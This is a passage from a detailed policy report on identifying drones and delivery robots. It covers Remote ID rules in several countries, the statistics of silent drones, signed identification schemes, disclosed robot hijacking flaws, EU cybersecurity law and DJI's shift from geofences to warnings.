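Local access is still patchy. DiSCVR was active at 25 of the country's 78 fusion centres, the offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Zoldi describes a "soft rollout" in which some special permissions do not yet appear and checks on a handheld device remain a goal. Most forces, by the FAA's account, still have to ask a fusion centre or a liaison agent to run the search, and an agency that wants its own account needs a DHS sponsor and approval. DroneDJ's *Rogue drone pilots face new FAA tracking system* (2026) suggests that officers can now identify a drone's operator within minutes of spotting it, which may be true for an officer with an account and a receiver.

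### Europe, Britain and Japan

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan also chose radio broadcasts that people nearby can receive, and none of them lets the public use the number to look up a name. They differ in which drones must transmit and what the message contains.

| | Who must transmit | Identifier | Position of the operator | Internet reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Drones that need registration | Serial number or session ID | Controller, or take-off point with a module | No duty |
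| European Union | Drones with class marks C1 to C3, and drones on higher-risk flights, since January 2024 | Operator's registration number and drone's serial number | Pilot, or take-off point if unavailable | Only in special drone-traffic zones |
| United Kingdom | Most class-marked drones since January 2026; most older and home-built drones of 100 grams or more from January 2028 | Operator's number and drone's serial number | Pilot, or take-off point if unavailable | No duty |
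| Japan | Most drones of 100 grams or more since June 2022 | Drone's registration number and serial number | None | No duty |

European law registers the operator rather than each drone, so the operator enters a registration number into every drone, which then transmits it. Police can trace that number directly to a person, whereas American police depend on someone having correctly entered the drone's serial number in the register. As in the United States, if nobody updates the number after a sale, it still identifies the seller. The rules also exempt many older drones without a class mark, as long as they are flown away from people.

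Japan's Remote ID broadcasts do not include the operator's position. This protects operators from strangers who might confront them, but an officer has to look up the owner and call them, whereas an American officer could walk over to the operator. Japan also exempts drones registered before the requirement took effect, so a drone there that is not broadcasting may be lawful.

The EU has gone furthest with internet reporting. Since 2023, its members have been able to designate areas of busy drone traffic, called U-space, where operators must also send their identity and position through a certified service provider. Because the requirement applies only in these areas, where phone coverage is likely to be good, it avoids much of the objection over rural coverage that the American proposal met.

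### Flights beyond the operator's sight

The United States may now return to networked data by a similar route. Most commercial drones must stay within sight of their operator or an observer unless the FAA grants a waiver, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Beyond Line of Sight*. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, Part 108, that would make flights beyond sight routine. These flights matter for identification because a receiver near the operator will often be out of range of the drone, and an officer near the drone will be far from the operator.

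Under the proposal, drones would still have to broadcast Remote ID, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Operators could also get real-time data from automated data service providers, a new kind of company that the FAA would certify. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says that flights would start from fixed sites with controlled access and that operators would need approval for the area where they fly. Police who saw a delivery drone could then use the list of companies approved for that area to narrow down who owns it, even without receiving its signal.

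The proposal would also pressure crewed aircraft to identify themselves electronically. A drone would generally have the right of way over a crewed aircraft that does not transmit its position, with exceptions around airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots of light aircraft without transmitters would have to give way to drones they might struggle to see. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

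The final rule is not yet law. On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent it to the White House office that reviews regulations, without making the text public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

In May 2026, the FAA told GAO that the final rule would provide a path to real-time, networked data on drone locations. How much this helps police depends largely on whether they can see the data. A delivery company may steer its drones from an office in another state, so a broadcast of the controller's position would direct an officer to a building hundreds of miles away. The officer would need to contact the company's duty desk, which could order the drone to land, but the current Remote ID message has no field for a phone number.

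## What silence from a machine shows

Remote ID helps police find the operator of a drone that transmits. Supporters of identification rules also expect help with drones that don't, because a silent drone should stand out once the others identify themselves. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Lawful machines identify themselves.
- Hostile machines stay silent, or they identify themselves and lead the police to their operators.
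- A silent machine is therefore probably hostile, so guards and police can concentrate on it.

"Hostile" here means the operator intends a crime, such as smuggling, spying or an attack. "Silent" means a working receiver nearby picks up no identification message.

The FAA made a milder version of this argument in its Remote ID rule. It wrote that the messages would help officials distinguish compliant flyers from those who might pose a risk, and decide who needed training or a penalty. Many commenters on the proposal objected that only lawful flyers would obey. The FAA replied that it could enforce the rule with fines and action against pilots' certificates, much as it does in crewed aviation. That may work on a careless hobbyist, but a smuggler who already risks prison is unlikely to worry about a fine. Still, the argument from silence doesn't depend on smugglers obeying. If they all ignored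 the rule and everyone else followed it, every silent drone would belong to a smuggler. The share of lawful flyers who transmit therefore matters at least as much as what criminals do.

### How many lawful drones identify themselves

That share is hard to measure. The study that press reports cite for it, known as A50, comes from ASSURE, an alliance of universities that researches drones for the FAA. Its final report is *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025). Between November 2023 and November 2024, the team ran seven Remote ID receivers at five places. Indianapolis and Fishers, Indiana, had two each, and Columbus and Terre Haute, Indiana, and Daytona Beach, Florida, had one each. The team wanted sites at large hub airports but couldn't get access, so it used the places available and warned readers against generalising from them.

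The receivers logged about 6,300 flights and 1,488 drones, counting each serial number once. The report gives the number of drones as 3,216 because it counts a drone again in every month it appeared.

Two-thirds of the messages came from within a mile of a receiver and more than 99.5% from within ten. These percentages partly reflect where people flew, and the team did not test the receivers with a known drone at a known distance. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the receivers, puts the range at about three nautical miles in built-up areas and seven in the countryside. US rules set no minimum range or transmitting power, and the team noticed wide differences between manufacturers. A guard may therefore receive nothing from a lawful drone because it is too far away or a building blocks the signal.

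None of this gives the share of lawful drones that transmit. A Remote ID receiver cannot count drones that send no message, so A50 shows how many drones it heard but not how many it missed. The percentages that people quote from the report come from the FAA's registers, as they stood in April 2025:

| Register | Entries | Entries that list Remote ID equipment | Built in | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
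| Commercial | 415,095 | 207,665 (50.03%) | 81.26% | 18.74% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 (30.51%) | 76.18% | 23.82% |

McNabb (2025), in *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study*, wrote that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones "were actually broadcasting" during the study. But the figures show only what owners had entered on a form. An owner may fly a drone that transmits without having listed its serial number, or may have listed a drone whose transmitter no longer works. A recreational entry may also cover several drones.

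The total is also uncertain. The FAA's 2026 compendium lists 392,359 active recreational registrants in 2024, which would make the recreational share about 35%. The share of flights is probably higher than the share of entries, since people are likely to fly a new drone with a built-in transmitter more often than an old one. Unregistered drones lower the share of flights. Half is a reasonable guess for commercial flights.

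### Newer figures

ASSURE's follow-on study, A83, began in November 2024. According to ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, it added sensors at some sites that receive both Remote ID and ADS-B signals from crewed aircraft, so that researchers can study their encounters with drones. DroneXL reports that A83 used 166 sensors at 64 locations, but ASSURE's *sUAS Traffic Analysis* gives the same numbers for the first year of A50, when the equipment recorded only drones made by the Chinese company DJI. A50 ended with seven receivers, so A83's results may not come from the larger network.

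Those results cover drones that transmitted. More than 96% were DJI models and slightly more than 1% came from the American company Skydio, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*, which reprints long passages of the 2025 annual report. Neither that article nor ASSURE's own summary updates the equipment shares from April 2025.

The 96% may still be weak evidence that some drones are silent. ASSURE earlier estimated DJI's share of sales at about 76%. If both figures are right, other manufacturers sell about a quarter of drones but account for less than 4% of those that receivers detect. Some of the missing drones may be silent, but others may be toys that people rarely fly. DJI's share may also have grown since the estimate.

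According to the FAA's compendium, recreational registrants listed an average of 1.26 aircraft each in 2025, up from 0.97 in 2024. Since they fly about three each, they have listed roughly two in five. The share that can broadcast Remote ID could be lower, because some listed drones may lack it, or higher, because one listed module can serve several drones in turn.

Remote ID coverage looks worse for heavier drones. In December 2025 the aviation law firm Rupprecht Law examined the older register, which includes drones of 55 pounds or more, for four manufacturers that it often deals with. It compared the start of each serial number with the codes of companies that had declared Remote ID equipment to the FAA. Of 7,459 drones, 4,612 (62%) seemed to have neither a built-in transmitter nor a module, and only 18 listed a module. The firm's founder suspects that many owners enter the wrong serial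 number, in which case some of these drones do transmit. But the number they transmit would not match the FAA register, so an officer who looked it up would find nothing.

### Lawful silence

Many drones may legally fly without broadcasting their identity. The largest group is drones under 250 grams flown for fun. From import records and an assumed lifespan of about three years, the FAA estimates that Americans had about 885,000 drones of this weight in 2025, a little over half its estimate for heavier hobby drones. Retail reports suggest that 60 to 70% of the lightest drones are toys and starter models, which seldom go far. The rest include good camera drones, which are more likely to appear over a power station or somebody's garden.

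Exempt drones sometimes transmit, however. DJI's Mini 4 Pro, which the researchers list as below the 250-gram limit, was the most common model that A83's receivers detected, at 19% of drones. Some of its operators were presumably hobbyists who had no duty to transmit.

Flying sites account for another large share of lawful silence. By the end of 2025, the FAA had recognised 2,655 sites where people may fly without Remote ID. In its 2025 survey, hobbyists with two or fewer listed drones reported an average of 45 flights a year, 21 of them at flying sites. Those with more than two reported 75 flights, 40 of them at such sites. About half of hobby flights may therefore take place at recognised sites, although the survey also counts a second kind of designated site, which gives no exemption from Remote ID. A drone that has Remote ID must use it even inside a recognised site. These sites weaken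 the argument only slightly, because the FAA publishes their locations and an officer can check whether a silent drone is over one.

Faults are harder to recognise. Just before enforcement began in March 2024, the drone-tracking company SkySafe tested Remote ID in drones from seven manufacturers. Only Skydio's worked fully as specified, according to SkySafe's announcement in ASDNews (2024). DJI had minor issues, Parrot needed improvement and Autel had major flaws. SkySafe rated SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec as not compliant. One EXO drone sold as having Remote ID transmitted nothing, so its buyer could have flown it believing it was identifying itself. SkySafe sells tracking data, so it gains when Remote ID looks unreliable, and manufacturers may have fixed these faults since. The results still fit the scarcity of other manufacturers' drones in A83.

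### The arithmetic

Suppose that, of a million drone flights, 1 in 10,000 is hostile, and that every hostile drone is silent. These are assumed values to illustrate the calculation. They give 100 hostile flights and 999,900 lawful ones.

If half of the lawful flights identify themselves, the other 499,950 are silent, as are the 100 hostile flights, so a silent flight is hostile about 1 time in 5,000. If 99% of lawful flights identify themselves, only 9,999 are silent, and the chance rises to about 1 in 100. The table extends the calculation and adds a case in which only half of the hostile flights are silent.

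| Lawful flights that identify themselves | Chance that a silent flight is hostile, if all hostile drones are silent | The same, if half of them are |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 21 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |

Even if no hostile drone identified itself, a silent drone would have an even chance of being hostile only if lawful flyers failed to identify themselves on just 1 flight in 10,000.

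Silence multiplies the odds that a flight is hostile by a factor equal to the share of hostile flights that are silent divided by the share of lawful flights that are silent. If every hostile flight is silent, the factor is 2 when half of lawful flights are silent and 100 when 1% are. The factor does not depend on how common hostile flights are.

The rate of hostile flights is unknown, partly because the FAA doesn't require operators to report their flights. Applying the survey averages to all recreational registrants gives about 15 million hobby flights in 2025. If 1 in 10,000 were hostile, there would be about 1,500 hostile flights. Texas police sensors alone detected about four-fifths that many incursions at the border in a year, so the rate for crimes of all kinds could be higher than 1 in 10,000. The rate for attempts to injure people is surely far lower.

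Hostile flights also cluster in some places. Suppose that 1 in 10 flights beside a prison carries contraband, and that all of those drones are silent. If half of lawful flights identify themselves, a silent drone there is hostile about 18% of the time. If 99% do, it is hostile about 92% of the time. A prison officer has good reason to investigate a silent drone near the fence, but a park keeper who sees one over a lake should probably assume it is a toy.

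The calculation assumes that the receiver detects every drone that transmits. If 99% of lawful drones transmit but the guard's receiver detects only half of them, about half of lawful flights seem silent and the chance falls back to roughly 1 in 5,000. Better receivers may therefore help as much as better compliance. A guard also needs another way to notice a silent drone, such as radar or a camera.

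### Hostile drones that identify themselves

If a criminal buys an ordinary drone and flies it unmodified, it will usually broadcast Remote ID messages, because the built-in system is on by default. Those messages may well expose the operator. Even if the drone is unregistered and its serial number cannot be traced to anyone, they still show where the controller is during the flight.

Other hostile drones could identify themselves at little risk to their operators. The identity message may be false, and according to *TBRD* (2025), which proposes a way to check these messages, US rules do not require one. If someone has hijacked a lawful drone, its true identity leads to an innocent owner. An attacker who does not care about being identified afterwards may use a properly registered drone, whose message looks like any other until the attack begins.

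If half of the hostile drones identify themselves, silence is half as informative at each level of lawful compliance. If half of the lawful drones are silent too, a guard learns nothing from silence, because hostile and lawful drones are equally likely to be silent. In either case, 50 of the 100 hostile flights transmit. With 99% lawful compliance, nearly 990,000 lawful flights also transmit, so about 1 in 20,000 transmitting flights is hostile. Guards who ignored every drone that identified itself would miss all 50 of those hostile flights.

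### What identification is still good for

Silence can contribute to a judgement about a machine but doesn't settle it. *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025), from CISA, the US agency that advises on protecting infrastructure, lists eight questions for guards to ask about a drone. One is whether it is detectable through Remote ID or other equipment, since an undetectable drone may have been modified. Others include whether it follows a perimeter, appears during deliveries of hazardous material, flies outside working hours or carries an odd payload. CISA expects most flights near infrastructure sites to be harmless, and it advises staff to log a doubtful case and watch for a pattern before treating it as a crime.

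Several weak signs together can be strong evidence. Suppose again that 1 flight in 10,000 is hostile and that silence doubles the odds. If hostile drones are also 50 times as likely as lawful ones to appear during a hazardous delivery, the two signs together multiply the odds by 100, and the chance that the flight is hostile rises to about 1 in 100. This holds only if the signs are independent. A drone flying at night with its lights masked, for example, may show two signs for the same reason, and a guard who treated them as independent would overestimate the danger.

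Identification is most useful against careless operators. They transmit because they have nothing to hide, and CISA notes that they will often comply when asked to fly elsewhere. They are also usually close by. In more than 92.6% of A83's recorded flight data, the operator was within half a nautical mile (about 900 metres) of the drone. Most of the flights in A50 lasted less than 35 minutes. An officer with a receiver might reach the operator in that time, but one who had to wait for an answer from the register probably would not.

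Police can also act on a drone's silence without proving hostile intent. Someone who flies a heavier drone without Remote ID outside a recognised site has usually broken the Remote ID rule, so officers have a reason to question the operator and the FAA can impose a penalty. Officers must still find the operator without a Remote ID message to help them.

Recorded messages also serve as evidence after an accident or a crime. In Indianapolis, A50's receivers recorded the track and altitude of a drone that collided with the Salesforce Tower. An investigator could use such a log to look for the owner without having seen the flight.

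Silence from a ground robot currently means even less, because US delivery robots are not required to transmit Remote ID. In China, a humanoid without a code may be older than the scheme. Silence is more informative in places with few lawful machines, all of them known. A university whose delivery robots all come from one company can list every one, and a robot on its paths that matches nothing on the list deserves a closer look. The guard at the office block could do the same with a list of the day's expected deliveries.

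## Authentication and hijacked machines

A number painted on the side of a delivery robot proves little, because anyone can copy it. A modern passport is much harder to fake. The issuing country digitally signs the data on the passport's chip, the border gate checks the signature, and an officer or a camera compares the photograph with the traveller's face. Like the painted number, the identity that most drones broadcast is relatively easy to fake.

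If the sender makes up an identification number, police who look it up will find no record and at least know that something is wrong. If the sender copies another machine's number, the look-up leads to an innocent owner, who may struggle to prove that the machine was elsewhere. A message can also pair a real identity with a false position, or describe a drone that does not exist.

### Keys, signatures and trusted lists

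A digital signature relies on a pair of large numbers, called keys, that a computer generates together. Robot 41 keeps the private key secret and never sends it, while the delivery company makes the public key available to anyone. The robot uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone can then use the public key to check that this private key signed exactly this message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. If the keys are long enough, nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

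To check the robot, the entry system at the office block sends it a random number that the system has never used before. The robot signs the number and sends back the result, and the entry system checks the signature using robot 41's public key. A recording of yesterday's answer would fail because yesterday's number was different.

The entry system must also verify that the public key belongs to robot 41. Storing the public keys of a few delivery companies is easier than storing the key of every robot in the city, because somebody would have to update the longer list whenever a company bought a new machine. The company that owns robot 41 signs a short statement, called a certificate, that the key belongs to that robot, and the robot presents the certificate along with its answer. The entry system can check the signatures on both in a moment, without an internet connection.

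The guard's safety then depends on who is on the trusted list. If the landlord trusts a company that signs certificates for anyone who asks, the signatures will be valid but the guard will be no safer.

### What the Remote ID rule requires

The US rule requires no such check. The message items listed in its May 2025 text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, do not include a signature. The industry standard that drone makers follow reserves space in the message for authentication data. According to *TBRD*, the standard's authentication method is optional, and an observer needs an internet connection to use it.

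The FAA's 2019 proposal would have required cybersecurity protection for drones' internet reports and radio broadcasts, but the agency dropped the requirement when it dropped internet reporting. One group of hobby flyers had commented that a radio broadcast raised no cybersecurity concerns, and the FAA agreed. Airbus's drone-traffic business had asked for a minimum standard of authenticity, and AX Enterprize, a small engineering company, had proposed a protocol for verifying that a message came from its stated sender. The FAA replied that these and other suggested additions were not essential to the rule's purpose.

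The FAA's view is reasonable if the worry is that someone will break into a drone, since a transmitter that only sends gives an intruder very little to exploit. But it overlooks the receiver, who may believe a false message. The agency also prohibited encryption of the required items, so that everyone could read them. That ban still allows authentication, because a signed message remains readable.

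The rule does require makers to design Remote ID equipment that is harder to alter or switch off, and the FAA mentioned anti-tamper stickers as a way to do this without adding much weight or cost. A year and a half later, the FAA decided that the standard the industry had submitted for approval was too weak because it relied on hiding certain settings from the user. In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), the agency accepted the standard only on the conditions that the equipment protect the message from being altered or disabled by any person, and that makers add further safeguards wherever hidden settings aren't enough.

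These conditions make it harder for an owner to silence or falsify a compliant drone's broadcasts, but they don't prevent false messages from a transmitter that wasn't built by a compliant manufacturer. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (July 2026) still described the system as open to false broadcasts and pointed to a newer danger. Many small drones can't reliably sense other aircraft, so engineers would like them to use Remote ID positions to avoid collisions. If they do, a false position that now only wastes a police officer's time could push a drone off course.

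### Signed Remote ID

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has designed a way to add signatures to Remote ID, called the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP). *DRIP Requirements* (2022) set the aim of letting observers check whether the information is trustworthy, with or without an internet connection. Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz (2024) set out the method in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification*. Two of the three work for AX Enterprize, whose earlier proposal the FAA had turned down.

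A drone using DRIP has to prove that its key is registered and that it holds that key. To prove registration, it broadcasts a chain of signed statements. The organisation at the top vouches for an authority, typically a country's aviation regulator, which vouches for a registry, which vouches for the drone's key. The drone repeats the last statement at least every minute and the others at least every five minutes. A guard's phone that already stores the others needs to receive only the last one.

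The chain alone proves little, because it is the same each time and anyone who recorded it could send it again. So at least every five seconds the drone must also sign something that keeps changing and that an observer can check, usually its position and the time. The guard compares the signed position with where they see the drone. If the two match, the drone in view very probably holds the key. If they don't, the receiver must reject the message as though the signature had failed.

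The standard recommends colours for showing the result on a screen. Green means that the signatures are valid and the position matches. Blue means all this and also that the registry vets the people it registers and the receiver's owner has chosen to trust that registry. The difference matters to a guard because a green result confirms the drone's identity but not that anyone has vetted its operator. Yellow means that the receiver lacks a key it needs, and red means that a check has failed.

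The FAA does not require DRIP, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 still assume that Remote ID broadcasts carry no authentication. The IETF is still developing related standards. Its April 2026 draft, *A2X AdHoc sessions*, considers a more conventional type of certificate and warns that at 256 to 286 bytes it may be too big for some radio links. Voluntary adoption is difficult because drone makers gain little by signing messages until phone apps check the signatures, and app developers have the same reason to wait for drone makers. A regulator could solve this by requiring signatures from a certain date, as the FAA did with Remote ID itself.

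### What signing costs

The older form of Bluetooth that many phones can receive carries only 25 bytes in each radio frame, so a signature has to be split across several frames. In an example from Wiethuechter and colleagues, a drone's ordinary Remote ID messages take up 8 frames a second. Sending one link of the trust chain adds 8 frames, and a signed summary of the messages adds 9, for a total of 25 frames. Sending signed full copies of the messages instead of the summary brings the total to 36.

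The recommended schedule is lighter because it sends the chain one piece at a time. It sends about 18 frames a second, slightly more than twice the unsigned load. The extra frames hardly matter when one drone is over the office block, but over a crowded stadium they make transmissions more likely to collide and get lost. The standard therefore includes a way to rebuild one missing piece, and suggests that a hovering drone might sign less often when the channel is busy. Newer Bluetooth and Wi-Fi formats carry a whole signed message in one frame.

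Authenticating a drone's Remote ID messages takes little computing time or energy. *ARID* (Tedeschi, Sciancalepore and Di Pietro, 2021) tested an authenticated form of Remote ID on a real drone, the 3DR Solo. At the highest security setting, the drone took about 11.23 milliseconds to produce a message, which fitted into one broadcast and used 4.72 millijoules of energy. Sending one message a second throughout a twenty-minute flight would use about 0.002% of the battery.

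ARID also hides the drone's identity behind a changing pseudonym, so strangers cannot follow an operator from flight to flight. But only an authority such as the FAA can trace the pseudonym or check that the message is genuine. The guard would have to send the message to that authority and wait, which brings back the delay that GAO found with register look-ups. Li, Jin and Levchenko's *CAPSID* (2024) builds on the random session IDs that the FAA's rule already allows and, according to *TBRD*, authenticates the messages with certificates.

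*TBRD* itself uses a different method, which Europe's Galileo navigation satellites also use. Before a flight, the operator's phone generates a series of secret keys and deposits a value derived from them with a trusted server. The drone adds a short code, computed with the current key, to each message and reveals that key in the next message. An observer can then recompute the code and check with the server, immediately or later, that the key belonged to that flight. Each key is revealed only after it has expired, so others can't use it to forge new messages.

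The authentication data takes 68 bytes per message, against more than 139 for the digital signature that the team used for comparison. On a small chip of the type found in add-on modules, the computation took 10 milliseconds. The signature took 1.2 seconds, too slow for the chip to send one every second, as the rules require. But the comparison puts signatures at a disadvantage, because the team chose a very high level of security that needs long keys. Most of the saving in size disappears in a comparison with DRIP's signatures, which are only 64 bytes long and offer ordinary commercial strength.

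With *TBRD*, nobody can check a message until the next one arrives, about a second later. That delay is short enough for a guard deciding whether to call the police, but it might be too long for two drones on a collision course. *TBRD* also limits the damage if someone captures a drone, because the drone carries keys only for the current flight. If it stored a permanent signing key, capturing it might let the thief impersonate it until someone revoked the key.

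### Can anyone check a ground robot?

Signing ought to be easier for a robot at a door than for a drone, because the robot is standing still, it can exchange messages in both directions, and a few thousand extra bytes make no difference over an ordinary wireless connection. Even so, robot registration schemes rely mainly on numbers.

China's 29-character code has no room for a digital signature, and the official accounts mention no secret key inside the robot, so looking up a code cannot show whether it is a copy. Checking that the three marks in the ministry's November draft match would not detect a careful copy of all three. The digital mark would be the natural place for a secret key, and the platform could publish the matching public key beside each entry, but the reported draft does not require this.

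Robot Registry Foundation's *The Global Robot Registry* describes a voluntary scheme that offers optional cryptographic identity. Anyone can register a robot for free and receive a permanent number within one to three business days. Records have four levels of verification, from self-reporting to certification by the manufacturer. At the lowest level, the number is no better evidence of identity than one painted on the robot. The signatures use ML-DSA-65, a method designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Each signature is 3,309 bytes long, which is far too large for a drone's Bluetooth broadcast but manageable for a robot at a door. The foundation is still "in formation" and looking for co-founders, so landlords can't yet rely on the scheme.

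In practice, a landlord who wants authenticated robots has to arrange it by contract with each delivery company. The company would give the building its public key and agree to a message format. A public standard would make these separate arrangements unnecessary, which is the best argument for the foundation's idea even if this foundation never becomes active.

### A genuine robot under someone else's control

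Robot 41 could pass every check even if an intruder had taken control of its software. Its certificate would still be valid, a tenant might have ordered lunch, and the robot would still sign the random number correctly, because it contains the private key and signs with it on request. Makers can put the key in a protected chip so that nobody can copy it to another machine, but the chip cannot detect whether an intruder controls the software requesting a signature.

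Researchers have repeatedly found flaws that would have let attackers hijack robots. In April 2022, the hospital-security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines, meals and linen around hospitals. Some would have let an outsider control the robots. Cynerio had worked with Aethon before the disclosure, and fixes were ready by then.

Repairs went less smoothly in 2025. That August, a researcher known as BobDaHacker reported that outsiders could command service robots made by Pudu, a Chinese company whose machines carry food in restaurants. Pudu did not respond until the researcher wrote to restaurant chains that used the robots, and then it fixed the problem within days. In September, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several four-legged and humanoid robots from Unitree, one of the two largest makers of humanoids.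 They had first contacted the company in May and said it had stopped replying in July. After the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them gradually.

Researchers found these flaws, and none of the disclosures described a criminal using one. The disclosures are therefore better evidence of how secure the machines were than of how often people hijack them. The slow responses are still worrying, because a flaw in one model affects every robot of that model until its owner installs the fix.

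If a hijacked robot keeps its identity, only its actions can reveal the hijacking. It may arrive when nobody has ordered anything, turn away from the lift it normally uses, or appear on the company's map somewhere its instructions did not send it. The company can notice most of this more easily than the guard can, unless the intruder has also falsified the robot's reports. Late discovery does more harm if the robot can also open doors.

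### Updates, revocation and stopping

The maker's main remedy is a software update that closes the flaw. Updates need signatures too, so that a robot installs only what its maker has approved. The updates must also reach owners, which is hardest to ensure for second-hand robots and for machines whose maker has gone out of business.

Revocation means taking an identity off the trusted list. If the delivery company learns that someone has hijacked robot 41, it can announce that the robot's key is no longer valid, and doors that receive the announcement will refuse the robot. A door that checks certificates offline will still accept the robot's key until its next update. Companies can shorten this delay by issuing certificates that expire after a day, but then a robot that loses its connection overnight may be locked out in the morning.

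A remote stop lets the company halt the robot, but the command may fail if it goes through software the intruder controls. A dependable remote stop therefore needs a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors. It also needs its own authentication, because anyone able to send a false stop command could strand a fleet on the city's crossings. A stop button on the robot's body avoids both problems, but someone has to walk up to the robot to press it.

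European law will soon require much of this. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a device or network, and it is coming into force in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents. A first warning to the authorities is due within 24 hours. This applies to products already on the market.
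- From 11 December 2027, makers of new products must protect them against unauthorised access and supply security updates, normally for at least five years.

The reporting duty would probably not have covered the 2022 and 2025 disclosures, since nobody had reported an attack. The later duties would have mattered more, because they require makers to handle reported flaws without delay and to give researchers a contact address. These later duties generally do not apply to a robot sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it.

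The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies to new machines from 20 January 2027, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious interference that could create a hazard. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it from a distance. The regulation does not cover aircraft. Its requirements address physical danger, so the Cyber Resilience Act is more useful when a hijacked robot quietly films a lobby.

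In the United States, the proposed Part 108 rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight would require operators to have cybersecurity policies and to notify the FAA whenever they lose control of a drone, according to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone*. Operators would also have to report intrusions into their buildings or networks, even if flights were unaffected. The firm warns that the requirements leave a good deal open to interpretation.

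None of these rules requires anyone to warn the guard. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns of an attack must tell the authorities and the affected users. The user of robot 41 is the delivery company. The landlord would hear about the attack only if the delivery contract required the company to report it.

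## No-fly zones and geofencing

A drone can prove its identity with a valid signature and still be somewhere it has no permission to fly. People use the phrase "no-fly zone" for three measures against this. A legal restriction forbids the flight. A warning in the operator's app alerts the operator to the restriction. A geofence is software in the drone that stops it from entering a mapped area.

| Measure | Who sets it | What it does to a drone at the boundary | Who can lift it |
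|---|---|---|---|
| Legal restriction | An aviation authority, such as the FAA | Nothing | The authority, by approving the flight |
| Warning | The drone's maker, often from the authority's map | Nothing | The operator, by dismissing it |
| Geofence | The drone's maker | Stops it | The maker, or the operator if the maker allows it |

A legal restriction on drone flights can cover a stadium for an afternoon or a whole city, as *Beijing tightens citywide drone restrictions* (China Daily, 2026) describes. Such restrictions depend on operators checking for them before they fly and on police and courts enforcing them afterwards. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reported that a 26-year-old Texas man faced charges for flying a drone in Houston during the tournament's restrictions while trying to film a church.

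No-fly zones and geofences can conflict because different bodies set them. A photographer's drone might not take off even with the FAA's approval, while another drone might be able to fly into an area that the FAA closed an hour earlier.

### How DJI's geofence worked

The best-known geofence was DJI's. The company introduced no-fly zones in 2013, when few countries had rules for small drones. A DJI drone used satellite positioning to compare its location with a stored map, and it would not take off inside a zone. If it reached a zone in flight, it slowed down and hovered at the edge. If it got inside, it landed automatically, and the operator could only steer it sideways as it descended, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

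In January 2015 a DJI drone crashed in the grounds of the White House. Days later the company announced an update to block flights within 15.5 miles (25 kilometres) of central Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. DJI called the update mandatory, but Kedmey (2015) reported that most owners would not have to install it.

In August 2015, drones flew close to airliners at New York's Kennedy airport on three consecutive days. Senator Chuck Schumer proposed a law to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but the bill stalled. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) suggested that the bill's failure to advance might not matter, because manufacturers seemed willing to act on their own. DJI had just announced a version of geofencing that used live data on temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires, and its rival 3D Robotics had introduced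 a geofence the same week.

DJI's new version also let some users, such as an airline inspecting its own planes, fly in restricted zones. Users could unlock some zones themselves after verifying their accounts with a phone number and a credit card. For others, they had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request. Unlocking a zone did not make the flight legal, so an operator near an airport could need permission from both the FAA and DJI.

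The geofence also depended on an up-to-date map. When a DJI Mini hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire on 9 January 2025, the FAA had already closed the area to drones, and DJI's blocks were still in force in the United States. A likely explanation, quoted by Hunterbrook Media, is that a drone must be online before take-off to receive a new restriction. The operator later pleaded guilty to federal charges and admitted losing sight of the drone before the collision, according to Straight Arrow News' *Drones linked to most near midair collisions at 30 US airports*.

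### From blocks to warnings

DJI began replacing its blocks with warnings in January 2024, in Britain and in EU countries with suitable digital maps, such as Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and DJI (2025) scheduled the remaining EU countries for January 2025. DJI made the change in the United States on 13 January 2025 and in all its remaining markets from 17 November 2025. The old no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts the operator but does not stop the drone. Owners had to go online and accept the update, so some drones presumably kept the old blocks for a while.

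DJI gave several reasons for replacing geofencing with warnings. Its old map followed an international standard for the airspace around airports and did not always match the FAA's map, while the new warnings use the FAA's data. Operators with FAA approval still had to wait for DJI to unlock the drone, and the delay was most serious for emergency services. DJI also argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had never required geofencing. The FAA confirmed to Hunterbrook Media that it doesn't require geofencing. DroneXL (2025) quotes Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, as saying that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor" because people could get around it.

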